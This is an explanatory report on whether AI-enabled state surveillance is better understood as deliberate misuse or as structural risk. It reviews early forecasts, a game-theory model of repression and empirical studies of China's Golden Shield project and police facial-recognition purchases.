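# AI Surveillance and Authoritarian Rule: Structural Risk or Deliberate Misuse?

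## What do "misuse" and "structural risk" mean when the harm is surveillance?

AI surveillance is the use of machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to identify, track or flag people from images, communications or records. Governments of very different kinds use it. British police scan crowds with facial recognition, which compares faces in images with a stored set. Moscow's metro lets riders pay with their faces, and police have used the same system to find people who joined protests. In Xinjiang, a region in western China, police run a platform that pools data on the Uyghur minority, including medical and utility records. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared these three systems with three others and found features that facilitate authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies.

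From 2018 on, writers on AI governance warned that AI surveillance tools would make repression cheaper and so strengthen authoritarian governments, meaning roughly those that face little political competition and few checks on executive power. Some writers classed this risk as misuse, in which a bad government gets hold of a powerful tool. Others called it structural, because the tool changes governments' incentives no matter who runs them. The label matters because it affects the choice of remedy. Keeping the tool away from one government makes sense if the risk is misuse, but may achieve very little if the risk is structural.

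### Accidents, misuse and structure

The terms come largely from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses an AI system unethically, most clearly with intent to harm. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the person who abused the system or the system that failed, which is only the last step in what is often a much longer chain of causes. They added structural risk, the risk that AI changes incentives or surroundings so that harm becomes more likely even if no one misuses a system and no system malfunctions.

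Their example is the European railways of 1914. Train schedules interlocked so tightly that governments had to decide on mobilisation quickly, and had to mobilise fully or not at all. On one well-known reading, this helped turn a set of mostly defensive decisions into a world war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology can contribute to harm while working as its builders intended, with nobody abusing it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, explain that many different people might set the avalanche off, so preventing it by policing individuals would mean stopping every one of them.

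All three types can arise from the same street camera. If police arrest an innocent passer-by because the software matched him to a wanted man, that is an accident. If a minister has the camera turned on opposition marchers, that is misuse. If cameras and matching software become so cheap that one interior ministry after another starts watching more people, though none set out to oppress anyone, the harm is structural. Better software would fix the accidental matches but might well make the misuse worse.

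*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its authors, defines "misuse" somewhat more narrowly than the 2019 definition, limiting it to cases where a user causes harm against the developer's intent. That suits a company worried about hackers but fits state surveillance badly, because a contractor who builds a system for the police to track dissidents intends them to use it that way. The 2019 definition covers that case, so it is better for this subject.

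Structure and technology can affect each other in two ways. In one, AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made submarines and missiles easy to track, even a government with purely defensive aims might feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war could be fought without any AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also include the erosion of privacy here, since AI makes personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell.

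Existing pressures also shape how people build and use AI. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

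Online censorship in China involves both structural risk and deliberate misuse. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how Chinese law requires companies to censor their own platforms, which created a market for censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built such tools with AI and now sell them to smaller firms, making compliance cheaper and faster. Commercial incentives spread the tools, but the Chinese government created those incentives and, according to the study, did so to encourage this kind of innovation.

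Calling a harm misuse implies that changing one agent's motives, or cutting off that agent's access to the technology, would make the harm much less likely, whereas calling it structural implies that the risk would stay about the same. Suppose a police chief refuses to buy a face-matching system for use against protesters. If the chief's successor would buy it anyway, because the price is low and the ministry rewards arrests, the refusal changes little and the risk is better described as structural. If the scheme was the chief's own project and ends with the refusal, misuse is the better word. Punishment and restrictions on access suit misuse. For structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe would look to norms and institutions that change many people's behaviour together.

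### A perspective first, a category second

Clarke and Whittlestone argue against treating "structural" as a third category alongside accidents and misuse, with each harm belonging to only one. They describe structural risk as first of all a perspective, a way of examining any risk for the incentives that make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to do harm. Accidents and misuse can both have such causes, so the question "what share of AI risk is structural?" has no good answer. One can ask instead how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

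They allow two categories only after that: AI risks with structural causes, and risks outside AI that AI helps to bring about. Neither category excludes misuse. If researchers publish a language model because their field rewards publication, and a propagandist then uses it to mass-produce falsehoods, the harm results from both a structural incentive and misuse.

The literature classifies surveillance as both a structural risk and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a loss of privacy that follows when AI increases the benefits of building surveillance systems, and they count it among the harms that don't require malice. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that sorts risks from many earlier documents, lists surveillance under "Malicious actors & misuse". These classifications are compatible because the first concerns why a system was worth building and the second concerns how somebody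 used it.

The structural perspective can be stretched too far. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, holds that most AI risks, including misuse, have structural underpinnings, and Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, says that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". They may be right, but a label that fits nearly every case does little to distinguish them, leaving only a question of degree. In a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, one of the two came close to giving up on sorting harms by cause, writing that bad outcomes come from malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a harm to be "mostly" one of them.

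### What an AI surveillance system does

Breaking surveillance into steps helps show where a particular harm arises. The steps are collecting images and records, matching identities, joining databases, flagging people, and sending officers. Machine learning matters a great deal at some steps and hardly at all at others.

Britain's live facial recognition, which runs on camera feeds as people pass, is a simple case. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a British government guide, describes how it works. Police first draw up a watchlist of people they want to find, then mount a camera on a van or a lamppost. For each face that passes, the software generates what the College of Policing's *Terminology* calls a mathematical representation of the features, and compares it with those of the faces on the list. If two are similar enough, a nearby officer receives both pictures, judges whether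 they show the same person, and decides whether to approach. The software deletes the biometric data of everyone who is not on the list.

The matching step uses machine learning. Developers train the software on large numbers of face images until it can match pictures of the same person. People decide nearly everything else, including who goes on the list, where the camera stands, and what happens after an alert. They also set the threshold, which is the degree of similarity that triggers an alert. Lowering it means that more wanted people are caught, but also that more innocent people are stopped.

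Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software in 2023 at the settings two police forces use. The software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on the watchlist and, with 10,000 images on the list, at most a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alert for anyone else. That risk is low for a single passer-by, but if 60,000 people walked past and ten of them were on the list, the software would flag about nine of the ten, along with up to ten people who weren't on it. So even with good software, a lot can depend on the officer who compares the two pictures.

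A face match identifies the person in front of a camera, but when police can join it to travel, phone and medical records, it can also show them how that person lives. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic made this point about the United States, where it said the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered, individually harmless details into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. Software does part of this work when it sorts texts by topic, picks out names or maps who knows whom. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) lists all of these as existing components of state surveillance.

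Flagging need not involve machine learning. Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathers some of its inputs with advanced computer vision, but according to the investigations that Sania and colleagues draw on, simple hand-written rules, not learned predictions, determined whom police detained. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* mentions reports of interventions that rested on uncertain probabilistic results, so machine learning may have done more than gather inputs.

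Someone then has to act on what the software finds. Weber (2025) writes in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that police in Chinese cities increasingly direct units from command centres using data that AI has sifted, though language models are starting to take over this role too. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese job postings and concluded that human reviewers in censorship still supply the political and cultural judgement the software lacks. In Moscow, past protesters described arrests shortly before big public holidays, when they had not yet protested again. This is preventive repression, which means acting against people before they organise or protest rather than punishing them afterwards. The metro cameras can find such people, but someone in the police decided to look for them.

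A person can be involved in a decision without exercising judgement. Sania and colleagues also cover Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. Investigative reporters found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was male. The Israeli military officially says that analysts verify each target against international law and its own directives.

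### Three questions to put to a case

The first of three working questions is whether the harm would stay about the same if one government or company behaved differently. If it would, that points to a structural cause. This single-actor test comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual.

Whether surveillance counts as misuse or structural risk depends on how large an actor one picks. A county police chief cannot change the national party's promotion rules, so they are part of the structure for the chief, even though the party's leaders chose them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind a single engineer or malicious user. Their idea is harder to apply to a dictatorship, where one agent may control the incentives of everybody below. The wording "government or company" accounts for this, because the fact that an official is replaceable does not absolve the state that employs the official.

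The test can also mislead when several culprits act together. In Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Browne discusses an example from Barry and Macdonald in which ten people push a rock downhill onto a car when any five could have done it. Without any one of them, the car would still be crushed. By the single-actor test, the harm looks structural, even though all ten are plainly to blame. The same problem arises if five companies are each ready to sell the same cameras to the same secret police.

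So a second question is needed: did the decision makers want the repression itself, or accept it as a side effect of another aim? This intent test and the technology test that follows were devised for this report and are not terms from the literature. Moral philosophers have long drawn a similar line, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes as the difference between harm caused as a means and harm merely foreseen. The law has finer gradations, which a comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists as intent, a known side effect, a known chance of one, a chance one should have known about, and pure accident. A city that buys cameras to prevent theft and ignores warnings about their use on protesters falls somewhere in the middle.

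Ryan and colleagues call intent the "crucial distinction" between systems, arguing that the harm comes from neglect in pluralistic countries but is deliberate in China. This is too simple as a rule about whole countries. Intent is better judged for each decision, since officials in a democracy can want repression and officials in an autocracy can cause it unintentionally.

A harm can be structural even when someone intends it. Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, writes that structural oppression need not result from "the intentions of a tyrant", but this doesn't mean that a tyrant's intentions make a harm non-structural. McKeown, in her chapter in Browne and McKeown's volume, distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. Nobody intends, foresees or could remedy the "pure" kind. Powerful agents could remedy the "avoidable" kind but don't, and they perpetuate the "deliberate"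 kind because they profit from it. Her example of the deliberate kind is sweatshop labour, which garment multinationals work to preserve and which states, lenders and consumers help sustain.

The technology test is whether the harm would have been much smaller without the AI system. If not, a government may still be guilty of terrible repression, but the case reveals very little about AI. The fair comparison is with whatever the police would have used instead, such as informers, checkpoints, paper files or an ordinary searchable database. As Sania and colleagues recall, Nazi Germany used IBM's machines to organise genocide decades before anyone trained a neural network to recognise faces.

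## What did early writers predict, and did they call it structural?

Between February 2018 and January 2019, a group of AI researchers, a neurologist, a historian and a former American official all predicted that AI would help authoritarian governments watch and control their people. Their arguments overlapped a good deal, though they disagreed about how much danger democracies were in. Hardly any of them discussed whether the harm came from misuse or was structural, partly because Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not publish their essay on structural risk until February 2019.

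### Why AI was supposed to help authoritarian governments

The first argument was about cost. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) observed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that states could already gather data on most of their citizens, but that many authoritarian governments could not afford to make good use of it. AI would show police whom to watch, for instance by mapping a network of contacts to find a group's current or likely leaders. It would also make watching each person cheaper by picking out the few video clips that deserve a human's attention. Once developers have trained a face-matching system, running it on many camera feeds costs much less than paying analysts to watch them.

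*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrates preventive repression with a short piece of fiction. A man called Avinash, angry about corruption, posts rants online and orders smoke bombs and materials for a protest sign. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a threat, although he has not yet protested. The report covers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, by about 2023.

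Nicholas Wright, a British neurologist who studies AI and politics, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2018 that AI offered governments of big, advanced economies a plausible way to get rich while repressing their people. For decades, he wrote, most political theorists had believed that a government had to free its people to get rich. With AI, he argued, censors could block political discussion while letting commercially useful information through, and planners with enough data could respond quickly to demand. Police could combine tax returns, medical records, bank statements and location data to predict who might dissent.

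Wright expected much of this monitoring's effect to come from people knowing about it. Self-censorship had been perhaps the most important disciplinary tool of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In Wright's view, people who knew that software was predicting their behaviour would start to act like model citizens, and some would eventually think like them.

He argued that digital authoritarianism only had to look plausible enough for governments to try it, and that an attempt could last a long time even if it eventually failed, as communism and fascism had. He did not claim that it would succeed. This caution is sensible, but it makes his prediction hard to refute, because both a lasting digital dictatorship and a collapsing one would fit it.

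Wright also edited a collection of papers for a US military programme that December, *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2018). Its summary gave a technical reason for expecting AI to favour authoritarian rule. Since about 2012, AI had improved most at perception (recognising images, speech and some patterns in data), which is what surveillance needs. Some contributors were more cautious. Shazeda Ahmed had studied Chinese cities where local governments and technology companies pool data to rate people's trustworthiness, and found that huge technical and administrative problems remained unsolved. Samantha Hoffman linked China's newest surveillance projects to much older Leninist methods of control, which suggests that the party would have wanted something similar with or without AI.

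*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda published that August, looked further ahead than the malicious-use report, which Dafoe had co-written. It put "robust totalitarianism" first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could shift power from the public to leaders. Dafoe thought the first-order effect of cheap surveillance would be to strengthen whoever could use the information, most plausibly governments. Autonomous weapons could also mean that a dictator no longer needed soldiers to agree to the repression.

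Dafoe qualified this claim as "first-order" and went on to list possible opposing effects. AI could help people with neglected political views find each other, or let voters coordinate, for example by promising to back a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate did the same. Personal AI advisers could make it easier to follow politics, though Dafoe expected good ones to arrive relatively late. New forms of encryption might let police search data for evidence of crime without seeing the data itself. Dafoe did not estimate which effects would be larger. The document mostly sets out questions for other researchers, so it is weaker as a forecast than the phrase "robust totalitarianism" suggests.

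*Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018), an essay published in *The Atlantic* that October, has the boldest title, but its claim is more hedged: AI "may" shift the advantage towards dictatorships, and other inventions might have the opposite effect. Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information and making decisions, the first spread among many people and the second concentrated in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody could process that much information centrally and still decide well, which he gives as one reason the Soviet economy fell behind. Machine learning might reverse this because it works better with more data. In his example, a government that put everything about a billion people into one database would get better algorithms than a society that respected privacy and had partial records on a million.

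Wright's prediction partly conflicts with Harari's argument, which depends on the ruler learning a great deal about what people want or think. If people who know they are being watched put on an act, as Wright predicted, the central database records the act, and a ruler might get obedience while still learning little about them.

A few months later, Feldstein (2019), in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, explained why a dictator might prefer software to policemen. Feldstein, who had worked on human rights at the US State Department, noted that ordinary repression takes a lot of labour. The Stasi's informers equalled 1% of East Germany's population. Repression is also risky for the ruler, because security forces strong enough to crush the opposition can also remove him. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. A ruler who uses software for most surveillance depends on fewer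 people.

Feldstein added that coups accounted for 48.6% of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988, but only 13% between 1989 and 2017. In the later period, popular revolts and lost elections were the most common causes. If crowds and voters were now the main threat, a tool for finding organisers early would be more useful to autocrats than before.

Feldstein's evidence on cost is weaker. Planned spending on security projects in Xinjiang rose from $27 million in 2015 to more than $1 billion in the first quarter of 2017. He calls this spending low compared with the price of a similar system without AI, but doesn't estimate that price. By his own account, the Xinjiang system also employed tens of thousands of security agents.

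### Misuse, side effect or structure?

Brundage and colleagues listed the state's use of automated surveillance to suppress dissent as a malicious use of AI, largely because of how they had defined their subject. They considered only cases in which someone uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine another's security, and they left out dangers that arise from "the dynamic interaction between non-malicious actors". Under that definition, surveillance could only count as misuse. They called the excluded dangers real and urgent, so the listing is poor evidence that they thought incentives were unimportant.

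They came close to the distinction elsewhere. They wrote that in liberal democracies, the use of communication technology to alter politics is more of an emergent phenomenon, produced by a web of companies, officials and others, whereas in states like China it is explicit and deliberate. Ryan and colleagues made a similar distinction between countries in 2025, and both versions are too simple for the same reason.

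Wright, Harari and Feldstein each described changes in incentives, but none classified the harm as either structural or deliberate. Harari's argument is the most structural, because if centralised data makes a government more efficient, it does so whoever is in charge. Wright argued that governments with a workable alternative to democracy would feel no pressure to liberalise. He also allowed for choice, writing that "ability is not the same as intention" before discussing what China's leaders seemed to want. Feldstein wrote of "misuse" but thought that even nominally democratic governments have a strong incentive to equip their security forces with intrusive technology, and that states would copy one another. He also thought China's government played a large part in spreading the tools as a matter of strategy, so his account includes both structural and deliberate causes.

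Dafoe's research agenda used a different term, "negative externalities", for all four catastrophic risks. Economists use it for harms that fall on people other than those responsible, as when a factory's smoke drifts over a town. The agenda's proposed remedy, better institutions, suits a structural risk. But the term fits repression badly, because secret police frighten dissidents on purpose, not as a by-product of their work. It fits better at an earlier stage, when a company that develops face matching for phones and shops also makes it cheaper for an interior ministry it has never dealt with.

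Totalitarianism headed Dafoe's list in August 2018, but it does not appear in the structural-risk essay he wrote with Zwetsloot six months later. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated AI's effects on structure with nuclear deterrence, cyber conflict, monopolies, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy. They conceded, in brackets, that the erosion of privacy could be malicious, but they did not mention surveillance states and gave no reason for the omission. Perhaps they wanted examples that could not be explained as misuse, and a dictator spying on the opposition looks like a clear case of misuse.

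By September 2020 Dafoe had linked authoritarian surveillance to structural risk. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, that could change many basic conditions of society, including the cost to governments of surveillance and repression. He argued that this view of AI makes structural risks easier to see. He compared AI to the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change, harms for which it is hard to blame any one person or group. Among the dangers this view helps reveal, he included authoritarian surveillance and, in the extreme case, robust totalitarianism.

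Blitzkrieg is an odd item on that list, since generals planned it. It is also the item most like surveillance, because engines made a new kind of attack possible and particular people then ordered it. Dafoe also suggested that economic competition between countries might already have reduced privacy. A reader replied that governments had caused much of the loss without being under strong competitive pressure, and that consumers had caused the rest by trading privacy for better or cheaper services. If the reader is right, a structural account of state surveillance needs some other incentive, such as a ruler's fear of revolt.

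The structural reading did not become standard. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted risks by cause into intentional, structural, accidental and internal to the AI system, and put surveillance with the intentional ones, alongside bioterrorism. It calls surveillance "top-down" misuse, by governments or companies, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. Yet in its scenario, governments reasonably worried about AI-assisted terrorism increase surveillance and keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands. This overcorrection allows a totalitarian regime to emerge, and AI then helps keep it in power. The scenario starts as a structural risk, because nobody at the beginning has to want that outcome, and becomes misuse once the regime uses AI to hold on to power.

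Hendrycks and colleagues propose, among other remedies, restricting access to the most dangerous AI systems. This may stop a terrorist, but it does little about a government that is trusted with access. They recognise the conflict and call for a balance between wide access to AI and the state's surveillance powers, but most of their specific proposals deal with terrorists and other small groups.

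### Five claims to check

Whatever they called the risk, these writers made five testable claims: that AI makes surveillance cheaper, that authoritarian governments adopt more of it, that this surveillance reduces dissent, that it keeps those governments in power longer, and that the same happens in democracies. Each could be true while the next is false. Police might get cheaper cameras and use them mainly to catch car thieves, or a government might suppress protest and then fall to a coup.

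The cost of watching one person, including the pay of officers who check alerts and make arrests, shows whether surveillance is getting cheaper. Total spending is a poor guide, because a government that can watch people at half the price may decide to watch three times as many. Wright put China's internal security budget for 2017 at no less than $196 billion, 12% more than the year before, but spending could have risen whether surveillance was getting cheaper or more expensive. If police forces bought AI systems and still needed as much money and as many staff for each person they monitored, that would count against the claim that surveillance gets cheaper.

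Wright and Feldstein both expected authoritarian governments to adopt more AI surveillance, by copying China or buying from it. They would be wrong if most such governments stuck to informers and checkpoints, or bought systems that their police hardly used. If democracies of similar wealth bought just as much, Wright and Feldstein would still be right about the adoption, but something other than authoritarian rule would have to explain it.

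The claim that surveillance reduces dissent is harder to test, because a government that buys cameras often hires more police and passes harsher laws around the same time. A fall in protests after cameras are installed is therefore weak evidence unless protests fall less in similar places without cameras. The claim fails if protests fall equally in both, or if surveillance provokes more protest than it prevents. Self-censorship also makes the claim harder to test, because an observer often can't tell whether people are quiet because they are afraid or because they are content.

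Rulers can lose power through a coup, a war or a quarrel within the ruling party as well as a revolt, so fewer protests would not show that authoritarian rule lasts longer. Feldstein's figures point towards entrenchment if revolts are now the main danger. Hendrycks and colleagues add that such regimes have often fallen at moments like the death of a dictator, and that AI could keep a regime in power through them because it is hard to "kill". If governments with extensive AI surveillance fell about as often as similar governments without it, that would be evidence against entrenchment. Such evidence will take time to build up, because few governments have had these systems for long and authoritarian governments can last for decades without them.

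The writers disagreed about the risk to democracies. Dafoe thought them vulnerable to "totalitarian backsliding". Harari noted that several were already building their own surveillance systems, and gave the example of Israel. By his account, its monitoring of calls, posts and travel in the West Bank allows surprisingly few soldiers to control about 2.5 million Palestinians. Wright thought that liberal democracies were unlikely to be won over. He recalled that in the early 2000s the US Congress defunded Total Information Awareness, a programme to combine medical, financial and other data on Americans, after the press and civil liberties groups opposed it, although parts survived out of public sight. Feldstein judged the risk "less acute" in advanced democracies and much greater in fragile or backsliding ones, such as Poland, Hungary and the Philippines.

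Weak and mature democracies therefore need separate tests. If mature democracies deploy these tools and their courts, elections and newspapers keep working as before, that counts against Dafoe's warning but is roughly what Wright and Feldstein expected. In weak democracies, the order of events matters most. A government that took control of the courts before it bought any cameras was becoming authoritarian without AI, though the cameras might still make the change harder to reverse.

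## When surveillance gets cheaper, do rulers repress more?

Early writers mostly assumed that rulers would watch more people if surveillance became cheaper. A hypothetical example shows this reasoning and where it can go wrong.

Suppose a ruler thinks a citizen has a chance p of organising serious opposition, which would cost the ruler L, counted in money for simplicity. Monitoring the citizen costs c and reliably prevents this loss, so the ruler gains by monitoring if p × L is greater than c. If p is 1 in 10,000 and L is $1 million, the expected loss is $100, and the ruler would pay no more than that for monitoring. If monitoring takes informers and plain-clothes officers at $5,000 per citizen, the ruler leaves the citizen alone. If cameras and software can do it for $20, the ruler monitors the citizen, even though the ruler is no crueller and the citizen no more dangerous than before.

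In practice, police think some people are more likely than others to cause trouble. Even at $5,000 a head, this ruler would monitor anyone whose chance of organising opposition was above 1 in 200, which might mean a few known activists. At $20, the cut-off drops to 1 in 50,000, which could include almost everybody. Cheap surveillance therefore makes the most difference to people the police previously had no reason to monitor.

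For a leader who does not count peaceful critics as a loss, L is zero. p × L is then zero however large p is, so this leader has no reason to monitor critics, even if the system is free. The leader might still buy cameras to catch burglars, and a successor with a larger L would inherit them and pay only the small extra cost of using them on the opposition.

Few leaders, including elected ones, are indifferent to losing office. Courts and newspapers restrain them partly by raising c, since a leader caught spying on opponents may lose votes for it at the next election. Autocrats face similar penalties. A book extract published by the Council on Foreign Relations describes a "dictator's digital dilemma", in which leaders who want digital repression also face public backlash and damage to their reputations.

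Dafoe's point about autonomous weapons and soldiers' consent also fits the example. If soldiers will not fire on a crowd, a ruler cannot pay them enough to do it, but he can buy machines that will. Surveillance software reduces a ruler's need for consent much less, because it can replace informers and the officers who watch the screens but not the people who make the arrests.

### When the opposition gets better tools too

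The example treats p as fixed, but the phones and networks that help police watch people also help people organise. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others are likely to do, to work out the combined effect.

In the model, a government chooses how much effort, r, to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much effort, d, to put into organising. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. The government stops the group before it can mobilise with probability S(r), which rises with r. If the group does mobilise, it brings the government down with probability G(d), which rises with d. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − S(r)) × G(d). The government gets 1 if it stays in power and 0 if it falls, minus the cost of repression. The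 opposition gets 1 if the government falls and 0 if it doesn't, minus the cost of organising. A higher level of technology, t, lowers the cost of additional effort for both sides.

Under these assumptions, better technology always increases repression. Repression becomes easier, and the government also expects a more active opposition and tries harder to stop it. The opposition may put in either more effort or less, because organising is easier but the government is more likely to crush the attempt. The government's risk of losing power can also rise or fall.

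Dragu and Lupu illustrate this with simple formulas. They set S(r) = r and G(d) = d, with costs of r²/2t for the government and d²/2t for the opposition. Each side increases its effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained, which gives r = td for the government and d = t(1 − r) for the opposition. Together, these give r = t²/(1 + t²) and d = t/(1 + t²), so the government falls with probability t/(1 + t²)². Four values of t show how these results change.

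| Technology (t) | Chance that repression stops the opposition early | Opposition's effort (d) | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.40 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |

The government is most likely to fall when t is about 0.58. Better technology increases that risk up to this point and reduces it afterward. In Dragu and Lupu's formula, the opposition's effort, d, keeps rising until t reaches 1, but past 0.58 repression grows fast enough to make the government safer anyway. They describe 0.58 as the point where the opposition starts to scale back, which doesn't quite match the formula. Because t has no real-world units, nobody can measure which side of the peak a particular country is on.

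Dragu and Lupu think facial recognition may help governments without being of much use to their opponents. If technology makes only repression easier, the peak disappears, and with the same simple formulas the chance that the government falls drops steadily, from 64% when t is 0.25 to 11% when t is 2. If technology makes only organising easier, repression still increases, because the government reacts to the more active opposition. A government would like to ban technology that helps only its opponents and welcome facial recognition. Dragu and Lupu infer that governments able to choose in this way are more likely to stay in power, and mention China and Russia as having well-developed controls.

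The claim that repression always rises follows from the model's assumptions, some of which are strong. The government cares only about power and cost, so the model cannot include a leader with an L of zero. In the model, repression always discourages the opposition and never makes it angry enough to try harder. The government also cannot win people over.

Even so, the model is useful for understanding how evidence about repression can mislead. Preventive repression tends to be less violent than shooting at crowds, so a country can become more repressive while becoming less violent. If nobody manages to organise a protest, no protesters are killed, and the figures on killings improve. Researchers who study only movements that reached the streets will also miss the ones that police stopped early.

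### Surveillance instead of public services

Rulers can also try to keep people content enough not to protest. In the invented example, suppose that spending $60 a head on clinics would prevent the same $100 loss. The ruler builds clinics while monitoring costs $5,000. If that cost falls to $20, switching to surveillance saves $40 a head, and the ruler no longer has a political reason to fund the clinics.

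Xu (2020) makes a related argument in *To Repress or to Co-opt*. Dictators struggle to tell committed opponents from people with milder grievances, because both hide their views. Welfare and public services for everyone can win over the milder group, leaving the committed opponents without supporters to mobilize. Surveillance lets the government find and arrest those opponents individually. It then has less reason to provide these benefits to everyone else, so if Xu is right, surveillance can harm even people whom the police never watch or arrest.

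Xu tested this on about 3,000 Chinese counties and city districts, using the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase linked population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and to software that searched online forums for keywords. If a petitioner on the police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. A second phase added street cameras, and later facial recognition.

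The system reached some places earlier than others, so Xu could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in places with the system to the change over the same period in places without it. The ministry had praised about 40 prefectures (the level of government above counties) for their work in completing the first phase. Xu took this to mean that they had finished by 2005 and that the other 280 or so had not. After 2005, counties in the early prefectures spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than the comparison predicts. Another method, which accounts for each county's spending the year before, gave 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds on the effect.

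For the second phase, Xu studied 660 counties where the authorities piloted the cameras, in three waves completed between 2008 and 2012. Xu measured repression using a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which had 4,531 usable detentions from 2006 to 2017. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 more detentions per county each year, a large increase compared with the average of 0.13. That is only about 60 more a year across all the pilot counties, though the database is bound to miss cases that no human rights group heard about. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where arrests were most common.

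The results on public services are more mixed. After the first phase, counties with the system spent about 29 million yuan more a year on security than expected from the comparison with other counties, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture. Their welfare spending may still have risen, but more slowly than elsewhere. Education spending showed no clear difference. After the cameras arrived, the pilot counties had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but about as many welfare centres and pupils. They also produced less grain, cotton and oil crops. Xu treats the lower output as a sign of weaker support for farmers, though harvests depend on many things besides the county budget.

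Xu doubts that higher security spending left the counties with less money for welfare, because the shortfall in other spending was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending. A harder problem is that police forces keen enough to win the ministry's praise might have spent more on security anyway. Spending in the two groups followed similar trends before 2006, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

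The central government set the conditions county leaders faced. It paid for most of the Golden Shield, which made surveillance cheaper for the counties (lowering c in the example), and it tied local leaders' promotion to keeping their counties calm (raising L). By the single-actor test, replacing one county leader would probably have changed little, but a different decision by the central government could have changed a great deal.

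Xu's results are also better evidence about digital surveillance in general than about AI. The first phase consisted mostly of databases, card scanners and keyword searches, and facial recognition came late in the second. The increase in repression apparently did not require machine learning, so these counties do not pass the technology test.

### Do police buy AI because of unrest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest in China leads police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases then reduce unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that win them.

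To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a project that automatically extracts events from news reports around the world. They sorted its 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020 into protests, demands and threats. Only about a quarter were protests, so most of the "unrest" here is demands and threats. To measure purchases, they searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those with any of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and public security agencies. One, from 2018, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang.

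This count is fairly broad. The list of firms includes the camera maker Hikvision, and the public security agencies include some "smart city" offices, so some contracts may not have paid for software that police used to identify people.

In the quarter after unrest rose in a prefecture, its police bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies) in unrest led to an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases, or roughly 0.7 more contracts for every 18 more events. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. The paper compared changes within the same prefecture and accounted for national trends, local income, population and government revenue. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it, and then fell back. This suggests that police were reacting to unrest rather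 than simply making purchases they had already planned.

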